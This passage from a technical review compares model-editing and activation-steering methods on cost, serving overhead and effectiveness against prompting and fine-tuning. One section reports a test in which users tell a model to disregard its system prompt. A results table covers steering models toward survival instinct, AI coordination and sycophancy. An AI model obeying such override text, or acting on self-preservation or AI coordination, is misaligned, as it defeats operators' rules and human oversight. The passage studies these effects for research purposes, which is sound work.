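| MQuAKE | 97 | 60 | 79 | 33 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 78 | 6 | 44 | 61 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that editing methods create a shortcut from the subject to the target word, much as an adversarial attack changes an image classifier's output without changing what the picture shows. This is plausible for ROME and MEMIT, because the value they store for a subject can't depend on whether "is" or "is not" follows it. Even when the edit uses a negated sentence, they still search for a value that makes the word "English" more likely.

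The evidence from negation is weaker than the paper suggests. Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but on Wiki-CounterFact the model rarely gave the target after a negated prompt. They also don't report how unedited models complete these prompts, and language models may handle negation badly even without editing. In this example, "is not English" is also true in the real world, since Darrieux's mother tongue was French.

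The true-or-false test is more convincing because it leaves out statements that the model already judged true before the edit. After MEMIT edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model gave the new CounterFact answer for 93% of prompts but judged only 37% of the new statements true.

### Fine-tuning as a rival

*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reported that ordinary fine-tuning with two small changes could match or beat specialised editors when making many edits at once. One change was to train only on the new answer, not the prompt.

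In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues show that the order of training affects how many edited facts a model retains. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 zsRE facts, finishing each fact before starting the next. By the end, the model retained 96% of the last fifth of the facts but only 51% of the first fifth. When they instead went through the whole set repeatedly, every fifth ended at 97% or more. Their full method, LocFT-BF, also trains in small batches and changes only one layer or one matrix.

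They compared it with other editors after 3,000 zsRE edits, with the models generating text freely. Each cell shows success on the edited prompts, followed by the average score on five general benchmarks.

| Method | LLaMA-3-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – / 57 | – / 45 | – / 59 |
| MEMIT | 26 / 26 | 24 / 18 | 40 / 48 |
| AlphaEdit | 65 / 55 | 3 / 15 | 3 / 16 |
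| LocFT-BF | 99 / 57 | 99 / 43 | 99 / 59 |

AlphaEdit preserved LLaMA-3's general abilities but ruined the other two models. LocFT-BF also scaled to many more edits. After 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, it scored 99.8% on the edited prompts and 57.6% on paraphrases, while the model's general-ability score fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

The comparison favours fine-tuning in one respect, because LocFT-BF trains on every fact many times, while the other editors process each fact once. To add a fact later, the operator has to keep the earlier facts and train on them again. Yang and colleagues argue that this is practical, since the training is light and real updates seldom arrive strictly one by one.

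LocFT-BF's edits carry over less well to other prompts. CounterFact tests this by putting irrelevant text before the edited prompt. LocFT-BF scored 33% on LLaMA-3, where MEMIT scored 48%, and only 12% on Qwen. Yang and colleagues report that training on more varied text closes this gap. They didn't measure whether the edits spread to similar subjects, which was fine-tuning's main failure in the original ROME experiments. Good scores on general benchmarks don't rule out this failure, because a model can do well on school mathematics and still place every Paris landmark in Rome.

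## What data, access and computing does each method need?

All of these methods need access to the model's internals. A customer who can only send text to a company's model can't read its activations, add a vector to them or change a weight. In practice, anyone using these methods has to run the model themselves, which requires having its weights.

Extracting a steering vector and tracing a fact require only forward passes, in which the model processes a text as usual. LoRRA, ROME and MEMIT also need backward passes, which compute gradients through the layers. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass and requires the GPU to keep the activations in memory.

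| Method | Examples and labels | Passes to prepare the change | Extra cost per generated token | Undoing the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | One pair of contrasting prompts | 2 forward | None, because it alters only the first positions | Stop adding the vector |
| CAA | 290 to 1,000 questions, with the matching answer marked | 2 forward per question | One vector addition | Stop adding the vector |
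| Inference-time intervention (ITI) | Answers labelled true or false (5,918 in the full set) | 1 forward per answer, plus small probes | One addition per changed layer, or none if saved as a bias | Stop adding the vectors, or restore the old biases |
| Reading vector | 5 to 128 stimuli, plus a few labels to choose sign and layer | 1 forward per stimulus, or 2 for a function such as honesty | One addition per changed layer | Stop adding the vector |
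| Contrast vector | Two opposite instructions | None in advance | Over three times the usual computing in total | Stop adding the vector |
| LoRRA | About 640 to 1,280 general instructions, without labels for the concept | 4 forward and 1 backward per example | None once merged | Remove the adapter, or subtract it if merged |
| Causal tracing | A fact that the model completes correctly | 480 forward per noise draw for ten tokens in GPT-2 XL | None | Nothing to undo |
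| ROME | One new fact, plus ordinary text once per model | Up to 20 gradient steps, each forward and backward | None | Subtract the weight change |
| MEMIT | A list of new facts, plus ordinary text once per model | A gradient search per fact, then forward passes at each edited layer | None | Subtract the weight changes |

### Counting the passes

Extracting a steering vector usually takes less compute than finding a good layer and strength for it. ActAdd extracts its vector with two forward passes, and CAA with 500 pairs takes 1,000. Testing 5 strengths at each of 32 layers on 50 multiple-choice questions takes 32 × 5 × 50 = 8,000 passes. If the model has to write 100-token answers, the same search takes about 800,000 passes, because each new token needs its own pass.

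Panickssery and colleagues used a search that needs less computing. They tried every layer at strengths of 1 and −1, then tried a range of strengths at the best layer. With 32 layers, five strengths and 50 questions, this takes 3,200 passes to choose the layer and 250 to choose the strength. They acknowledge that this search can miss a layer that works best at some other strength. They also chose the layer on the same 50 questions that they used to report the results, so an operator needs a separate set of questions to get an unbiased estimate.

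Preparing the examples doesn't have to take much human work. Panickssery and colleagues took most of their questions from existing datasets and used GPT-4 to write the ones for hallucination and refusal.

ITI needs more labels. One pass over each of the 5,918 labelled answers gives the outputs of all 1,024 heads, and the probes are small enough to train quickly. Li and colleagues found that truthfulness levelled off early as they added training questions. They put the minimum at about 40 samples, apparently meaning questions, each with about seven labelled answers. To choose the strength and the number of heads, they used 81 questions, half to find the directions and half to test them. Testing each setting meant generating full answers and grading each one.

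LoRRA needs more computing per example. In Zou and colleagues' algorithm, the original model processes each example three times, with a positive, a negative and a neutral instruction. The adapted model then runs one forward and one backward pass on it. Training for 80 steps with 16 examples each therefore takes 5,120 forward passes and 1,280 backward passes.

Of these methods, causal tracing needs the least data and the most forward passes. A ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL has 10 × 48 = 480 combinations of token and layer, and each needs its own restored run. Ten noise draws bring this to 4,800 restored runs, plus one clean run and ten corrupted ones. Tracing 1,000 prompts of this length would take about 4.8 million runs, and adding separate maps for the MLPs and attention would triple that number.

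Some ways of choosing which layers to edit take less computing than causal tracing. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, applied the logit lens to 10,000 prompts in LLaMA-7B and compared how the old and new answers ranked at each layer. This takes one forward pass per prompt, because a single run gives the rankings at every layer. Unlike tracing, it doesn't test whether an activation influences the answer.

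### What the editors compute only once

ROME and MEMIT both need the matrix C, the summary of ordinary keys that the operator estimates by running the model on Wikipedia text. C depends on the model and the layer but not on the fact being edited, so the operator can save it and reuse it for every later edit. MEMIT needs one such matrix for each layer it changes.

A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 numbers, so the matrix C has about 41 million entries and takes up 164 megabytes at four bytes per entry. In LLaMA-3 8B, where keys have 14,336 numbers, C takes up about 0.8 gigabytes per layer.

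The layer also needs to be chosen only once, so neither editor needs a new causal trace for each fact. Tracing a fact with ten noise draws would take thousands of forward passes, compared with 20 gradient steps for the edit itself, and Hase and colleagues found that tracing hardly helps in choosing a layer.

Meng and colleagues report that MEMIT took about 7.4 hours to edit 10,000 facts in GPT-J, or roughly 2.7 seconds per fact. Most of this time presumably goes into the gradient search, because MEMIT repeats it for every fact, while the matrix formula handles the whole batch at once.

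Undoing a single ROME edit takes very little storage. The change is the product of two vectors, with 1,600 and 6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL, so storing 8,000 numbers is enough to reverse a change to about 10 million weights. Subtracting an edit from the middle of a sequence may shift the outputs of later edits, because ROME calculated them for a matrix that already contained the earlier one.

### When steering costs nothing at run time

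An operator can save some steering vectors in the model itself. ITI replaces the output xᵢ of each chosen head with xᵢ + ασᵢdᵢ. The layer then multiplies each head's output by a matrix Qᵢ and adds up the results:

Σ Qᵢ(xᵢ + ασᵢdᵢ) = Σ Qᵢxᵢ + α Σ Qᵢσᵢdᵢ

The first sum on the right is what the layer would have added to the residual stream without the intervention. The second sum doesn't contain x, so it is the same vector for every token of every prompt. The earlier worked example for ITI shifted a head's output by (4.5, 6). If Q turns (a, b) into (a, b, a + b), that shift adds (4.5, 6, 10.5) to the stream, whatever the head's original output was.

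Many layers already add a constant vector, called a bias, to their output. The operator can add the steering vector from inference-time intervention (ITI) to this bias, so the model needs no extra step at run time. Li and colleagues published a version of LLaMA-2-7B with ITI built in this way. If the layer has no bias, the operator has to add one.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) states that a constant offset can't be absorbed into the weights. This is true of a weight matrix by itself, because a matrix always turns a zero input into a zero output. Projection works the other way round and needs no bias. If d has length one, removing the component along d from the output Wz gives

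Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

so the operator can replace W with W − ddᵀW.

A bias acts at every token position, so saving an ActAdd or CAA vector as a bias would change what the method does. ActAdd alters only the first positions, and CAA does not alter the positions in the user's prompt.

A contrast vector can't become a bias because it is different for every input. Computing it takes two extra runs of the model, each with an added instruction, so the method needs over three times the usual computing. LoRRA moves this extra computation into training. Activation capping also depends on the input, but it needs no extra runs, only a dot product and an addition at each token.

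### Operation counts and measured times

Panickssery and colleagues needed about five minutes on one NVIDIA L40 GPU to compute a CAA vector for Llama 2. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on up to 1,000 examples of the same behaviour took about ten minutes on two such GPUs, which is four times as much GPU time. Neither figure includes the search for a good layer and strength.

Adding the vector takes almost no arithmetic. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) counts 2n operations per token for a model of width n, one multiplication and one addition for each number in the vector. For Llama-2-7B this is 8,192 operations, while generating a token takes about 13 billion. By the same paper's formulas, a 100-token steering prompt adds about 53 million operations per generated token, or 0.4%, because each new token attends to the prompt. The model also has to process the prompt before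 it answers.

Steering vectors and steering prompts both add little computation, but in *On representation steering* (2025), Wu warns against saying that steering takes little computation without calculating how much. A prompt's share of the total computation shrinks further as the conversation gets longer. The difference in memory is larger. In Llama-2-7B, a vector for one layer takes up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, whereas the stored keys and values for 100 prompt tokens take up about 52 megabytes.

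Measured delays can be far larger than these counts suggest. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), a model on one H100 GPU took about 10 milliseconds per token without steering and 15 with it. The gap widened when the GPU handled more requests at once.

Most of the slowdown seems to come from the software. Researchers usually steer with a hook, a piece of code that interrupts the model at a chosen layer. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) timed three steering methods on a robot-control model running on a B200 GPU. CAA lengthened each call from 127 to 159 milliseconds, about 25%. A method that multiplies the activation by a large matrix took almost exactly as long as one that only adds a vector, so the delay came from calling the hook, not the arithmetic.

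More elaborate steering can require noticeably more computing. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) introduces FLAS, which trains a network to produce the shift for any concept, so operators don't have to extract a vector for each one. The network is about as large as an extra transformer layer and may run several times per token. The researchers expect it to add 25–30% to the time per token on a model with 2 billion weights, even after optimisation.

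### Steering inside serving software

Companies serve models to many users with specialised software, such as the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains why the optimisations that make these programs fast also make activations hard to reach. The programs join tokens from unrelated requests into one long batch, split long prompts into pieces, and divide each layer among several GPUs. They also record sequences of GPU operations in advance, as CUDA graphs, which leaves no obvious place for a hook. Goodfire modified SGLang and used it to steer Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, as it reasoned.

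Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, built steering into vLLM and measured the slowdown. They ran a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one A6000 GPU and steered at every generated token. Their steering vectors contained only zeros, so that steering wouldn't change the length of the answers. The table shows total tokens per second across a batch of requests.

| Steering | Answers up to 128 tokens | Answers up to 2,048 tokens |
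|---|---|---|
| None | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 9,194 | 7,244 |
| All 28 layers | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors in all layers | 8,307 | 6,854 |

Steering all the layers cut throughput by 12% on short answers and 6% on long ones. Steering a single layer caused most of that loss, which again suggests a fixed software overhead. The slowdown was larger for a single request, at 21% for short answers with all layers steered. The overhead should matter less in a larger model, where each layer takes longer to compute.

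Xu and colleagues also report that their system is 11 to 22 times as fast as older steering tools on batches of long answers. Much of this advantage comes from vLLM itself, because the older tools run the model with a slower library.

Serving software can apply a different vector for each user if it tracks which tokens belong to whom. *vLLM-Lens*, an add-on for vLLM, uses the boundaries between requests in the shared batch to add each request's vector only to that request's tokens. When several GPUs share a layer, all of them have to apply the vector. *vLLM-Lens*'s developers have run it on models with up to a trillion weights. On a model with 30 billion weights, they measured a slowdown of about 20% when copying activations out of the model. Steering doesn't require that copying, so it may slow the model less.

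IBM's add-on, described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), handles the hook problem differently, by building the steering step into the CUDA graphs instead of interrupting them. Each request can set its own vector, strength and layers. The paper describes the slowdown as small but gives no figure.

The closest measurement of a mixed batch used small fine-tuned adapters. *Scute* (2026) served 1,024 users, each with a separate adapter of a few megabytes, from one A6000 GPU. At 8 requests per second, 82% of requests met the speed target (a first token within one second and each later token within a tenth of a second), compared with 9% on an unmodified serving engine. Steering vectors need much less memory. For a model as wide as Llama-2-7B, 1,024 single-layer vectors would take up about 8 megabytes in total, so storage is unlikely to limit how many users can have their own.

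## Do steering vectors beat prompting and fine-tuning?

A steering vector made from a difference in means is usually less effective than a well-written prompt, and often less effective than fine-tuning. Vectors trained by gradient descent have closed much of the gap, and in some tests have outperformed prompting. Steering can also add to the effect of a prompt or fine-tuning, and it can keep working when a user tells the model to ignore its instructions.

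### What a fair comparison needs

Each method should get the same examples, a similar amount of tuning and the same scoring. Tuning is the hardest to equalise, because researchers typically try dozens of layers and strengths for a steering vector but may test only the first prompt they write. Panickssery and colleagues tried several prompts against contrastive activation addition (CAA), but acknowledge that more effort might have found better ones. They also left the learning rate and other settings of their fine-tuning baseline untuned. In *On representation steering*, Wu advises researchers to start from a prompting baseline, because steering saves too little computing to justify it otherwise.

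The score has to count more than the target behaviour, because strong steering can ruin the text. One solution is to rate the concept (c), the relevance to the instruction (i) and the fluency (f) from 0 to 2 each, and take the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, whereas the ordinary average of 2, 2 and 0 is 1.33.

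### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used this score to compare a dozen methods on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers. Fine-tuning used only the answers with the concept. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept to go before the user's instruction.

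The test instructions were ordinary requests from Alpaca-Eval, a benchmark for chat assistants. For each concept, the researchers ran each steering method on ten instructions at 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five. A language model judged the answers.

The table's steering scores are averages over the two layers. LoRA trains low-rank changes to the weights, and LoReFT trains low-rank changes to the activations. ReFT-r1, which the researchers introduced, trains a single vector for both detection and steering. The last column gives the AUROC for detecting whether a text contains the concept, averaged over both models.

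| Method | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |

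Prompting scored much higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the difference-in-means steering vector scored the same on both. This is presumably because the larger model follows instructions better, which helps prompting but not steering.

The data may have put the difference in means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, in reply to different instructions, so the vector probably also reflects differences in style and subject. CAA's contrast pairs, however, differ only in the answer letter. Many of the concepts are also about particular words, which are easy to request in a prompt.

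Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders scored low partly because their features were poorly described. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines. However, it appears to choose each feature's strength on the same 20 instructions it uses for the final score, which would favour steering over prompting.

Mediocre text can still get a good harmonic mean. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) required minimum fluency and relevance ratings in an AxBench comparison across 50 concepts. A minimum of 1.0 hardly changed the results. Above 1.2, scores dropped sharply, especially for the methods with the strongest steering effects. At 1.7, for each concept, at least one method failed.

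### Detection gives a different ranking

The difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 detected concepts best, with no significant difference between them. Asking a language model whether the text contained the concept was the next best method. Although the probe was among the best detectors, it was among the worst methods for steering, much as in inference-time intervention.

Better detection also failed to improve steering with sparse autoencoders. Choosing the feature that best separated the training examples, instead of relying on feature descriptions, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, while the average steering score slipped from 0.165 to 0.157.

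The detection test was fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words, without access to any activations, scored 0.914.

### Training vectors on preferences

The Stanford group behind AxBench followed it with a better way to train vectors. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, call it reference-free preference steering (RePS). Each training example has an instruction x, an answer y꜀ that contains the concept, and an answer y that doesn't. With the vector added, the model should prefer y꜀, so training raises

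Δ = (β/|y꜀|) log p(y꜀ | x) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x)

Dividing by the number of tokens, |y꜀| or |y|, keeps an answer's length from deciding the result. The factor β is at least 1 and gives y꜀ more weight when y꜀ is unlikely under the unsteered model. A second term trains the model to prefer y instead when the activation's component along the vector is removed.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, instead train steering to imitate a prompt. They ran models on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), reproduces this variation with the gate mentioned earlier:

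h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, and the trained parameters w and b determine how much of z to add, given the activation h. The best-performing version of PSR steers every layer and is trained to minimise the squared distance to the activations that the prompt produces.

The table compares both methods with the original AxBench results. The layer applies to the methods that steer only one.

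| Model and layer | Difference in means | RePS vector | PSR, all layers | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.297 | 0.756 | – | 0.698 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.178 | 0.606 | 0.871 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.322 | 0.892 | 1.120 | 1.075 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.158 | 0.624 | – | 1.072 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | – | 1.230 | – | 1.486 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | – | 1.269 | – | 1.547 |

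RePS beat prompting in one of the four Gemma-2 settings. In the other three, it closed 51% to 77% of the gap between difference in means and prompting. On the Gemma-3 models, it reached a little over 80% of the prompting score. The preference objective itself contributed little of this on the larger models, where vectors trained only to predict the concept answers scored 1.219 and 1.228. The researchers also tried 72 to 168 hyperparameter combinations for each training method, but did no comparable search for the prompts.

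PSR slightly outperformed prompting in both settings, but on the 2B model its answers were noticeably less relevant than those from prompting. A constant vector in every layer, trained on the same target, already scored 0.783 and 1.053, so most of PSR's improvement over the difference in means doesn't come from varying the strength.

On three personality traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), PSR scored higher than prompting at the same coherence: 92.5 against 91.5 on Llama-3.2-3B, 96.4 against 95.7 on Llama-3.1-8B, and 83.9 against 71.6 on Qwen2.5-7B. Single-layer difference-in-means steering scored between 29 and 35. PSR can surpass the prompts it imitates partly because Heyman and Vandeputte trained it only on answers where prompting had worked. This training requires a prompt that works at least some of the time.

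Formatting instructions were harder for PSR. Gemma-2-9B followed 86% of them with prompting and 72% with the best version of PSR. Some of these instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector for "use sections" can't express.

### Steering only the first token

A prompt acts on later text only through attention, so Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked when steering an existing token could have the same effect as adding a prompt token. An attention head outputs an average of the values at earlier positions, weighted by the attention each one gets. Suppose the user's last token has weight 1 and value 2, and an added prompt token has weight 3 and value 10. Together they contribute 1 × 2 + 3 × 10 = 32 to the weighted sum, with a total weight of 4. Steering could produce the same output without the prompt token by giving the user's last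 token weight 4 and value 8.

Zhu and Zhu prove that such a change exists under certain conditions, but only for one head and with the rest of the context fixed. The match is less accurate for later tokens because they distribute their attention differently, and it tends to worsen as the prompt gets longer.

In Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, steering only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there, often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general abilities. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a math problem in a box, while steering worked better for safety and for giving the final answer in plain text. Models may box such answers by default, so steering may be most useful when an instruction goes against a model's default behavior.

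### When steering costs coherence

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to several sparse autoencoder features. They asked two Llama models 171 MMLU questions while trying to bring out 14 behaviours. GPT-4o-mini rated the behaviour and coherence of the models' reasoning on scales up to 5.

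| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64 |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66 |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46 |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53 |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86 |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87 |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73 |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79 |

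Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but it made the text less coherent and the answers less accurate. Steering the 8B model to be educational cut its accuracy to 25%. In an earlier, smaller test, *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a model steered to be creative was asked for a story and wrote "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas".

The prompt kept the text coherent partly because it changed so little, raising the behaviour score on the 70B model by only 0.02. Sprejer and colleagues expect their findings to apply to similar feature-based methods, but the earlier test gives some reason to doubt this, because behaviour and coherence on the 70B model were both better when a language model picked the features than with Auto Steer.

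### Adding a vector to a prompt or to fine-tuning

CAA moved five of seven behaviours further than a system prompt alone did. Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the questions used to build the vectors. The table shows GPT-4's ratings of the model's written answers, on a scale up to 10.

| Behaviour | Neither | Vector | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
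| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Myopic reward | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

Fine-tuning alone had a larger effect than the vector alone on five behaviours. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model strengthened the effect on three of them, corrigibility, hallucination and myopic reward, but cancelled the gain from fine-tuning on refusal. Fine-tuning towards sycophancy taught the model to pick the sycophantic option in multiple-choice questions, but only the vector's effect carried over to written answers.

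Newer steering methods combine better with prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte added a single-layer PSR vector to prompts with formatting instructions. The share of instructions followed rose from 72% to 90% on Phi-3-mini, from 67% to 83% on Gemma-2-2B, from 62% to 86% on Mistral-7B and from 86% to 93% on Gemma-2-9B. Coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100.

### When a user overrides the prompt

A system prompt is text, so a user can write more text to counteract it. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules about what a model must not write. For the steering version, they applied the RePS vector in the negative direction. Users then told the model to disregard its system prompt. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the model kept to the rule, how fluently it wrote, and how well it followed the rest of the instruction.

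| Model | System prompt | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The system prompt did worse on the larger model, probably because that model also follows the attacker's instructions better. Steering doesn't depend on which instructions the model follows. On smaller models, steering's advantage depended on the layer. For Gemma-2-9B, the vector scored 0.952 at layer 20 but only 0.518 at layer 31, where the prompt did slightly better at 0.561.

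In a separate test, prompting suppressed concepts better than steering on every model when the user's request called for the concept but didn't attack the system prompt. Operators therefore have more reason to steer if they expect hostile users.

### Steering as a form of adaptation

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering is a way to adapt a trained model to a new purpose, like fine-tuning and prompting, as well as a tool for studying models. They therefore propose judging all three methods by the same eight criteria: reliability, generalization, specificity, computing, data, usability, reversibility, and composability (whether several adaptations work together).

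Difference-based steering gets good ratings on five of eight criteria (reliability, specificity, compute, data and reversibility) and mixed ratings on the other three. Prompting gets mixed ratings for reliability and generalization because small changes in wording can alter the result. Full fine-tuning is more reliable but expensive and hard to reverse.

The proposal is useful because many steering papers compare vectors only with other vectors. The favourable ratings for reliability and specificity are harder to accept, since steering often shifts the model's responses to individual inputs in the wrong direction and changes behaviours that the operator didn't target.

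### Activation shifts and weight updates

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, give a mathematical reason for treating steering and fine-tuning alike. Write the output of an MLP as Wm, where m is the vector that enters its second matrix W. Fine-tuning changes the earlier weights, which shifts m by Δm, and it changes W by ΔW. If both changes are small, their product is negligible, and the output changes by about

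WΔm + ΔW·m

Steering before the MLP produces only the first term of the change. Steering after the MLP can also produce the second, by adding a vector equal to ΔW·m. The researchers steer after the whole layer because this also captures changes in attention.

The required shift contains m, so it differs from token to token, and a fixed steering vector can't match it exactly. Adila and colleagues train small low-rank adapters that compute a shift from each activation, which is steering only in a broad sense. On six reasoning and language tests, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, these adapters scored on average within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning while training at most 0.04% as many parameters. One fixed vector per layer fell short by an average of 1.7 to 4.7 points. The adapters didn't always beat LoRA, which scored 1.7 points higher on Qwen 3 4B.

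Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use the relationship in the other direction, to turn a fine-tuned adapter into a steering vector. They apply the adapter at strength s, measure how fast the activation changes as s rises from zero, and average this rate over many prompts:

v = average of ∂h/∂s at s = 0

They report that such vectors control single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods.

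This approximation has two sources of error. Suppose an adapter at strength s changes one number in the activation to 1 + 2s + 3s². The vector includes only the 2s term, so it gives 1.2 instead of 1.23 at s = 0.1, but 3 instead of 6 at s = 1. The coefficient of s can also differ between prompts. If it is 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, the vector uses the average, 2, for both. Kunda and colleagues prove bounds on both errors, which depend on how sharply the activation curves as the strength and the input change.

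Steering and fine-tuning still differ when the changes are small. Changing the MLP's second matrix alters the MLP's output but not the stream that enters the MLP, while steering after the layer acts on the sum of the two and usually can't separate them. Adila and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of change together and forced them into perpendicular directions, with mixed results. On grade-school mathematics, Gemma-3-1B scored 24.4% with the combined method and 23.4% with full fine-tuning, but on a test of pronouns Llama-3.2-1B scored 59.3%, well below the 64.3% it scored with a larger LoRA adapter.

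The approximation also fails for much practical steering. Turner and colleagues' anger vector, for example, was far longer than the activation it changed, and no small weight update corresponds to a shift that large.
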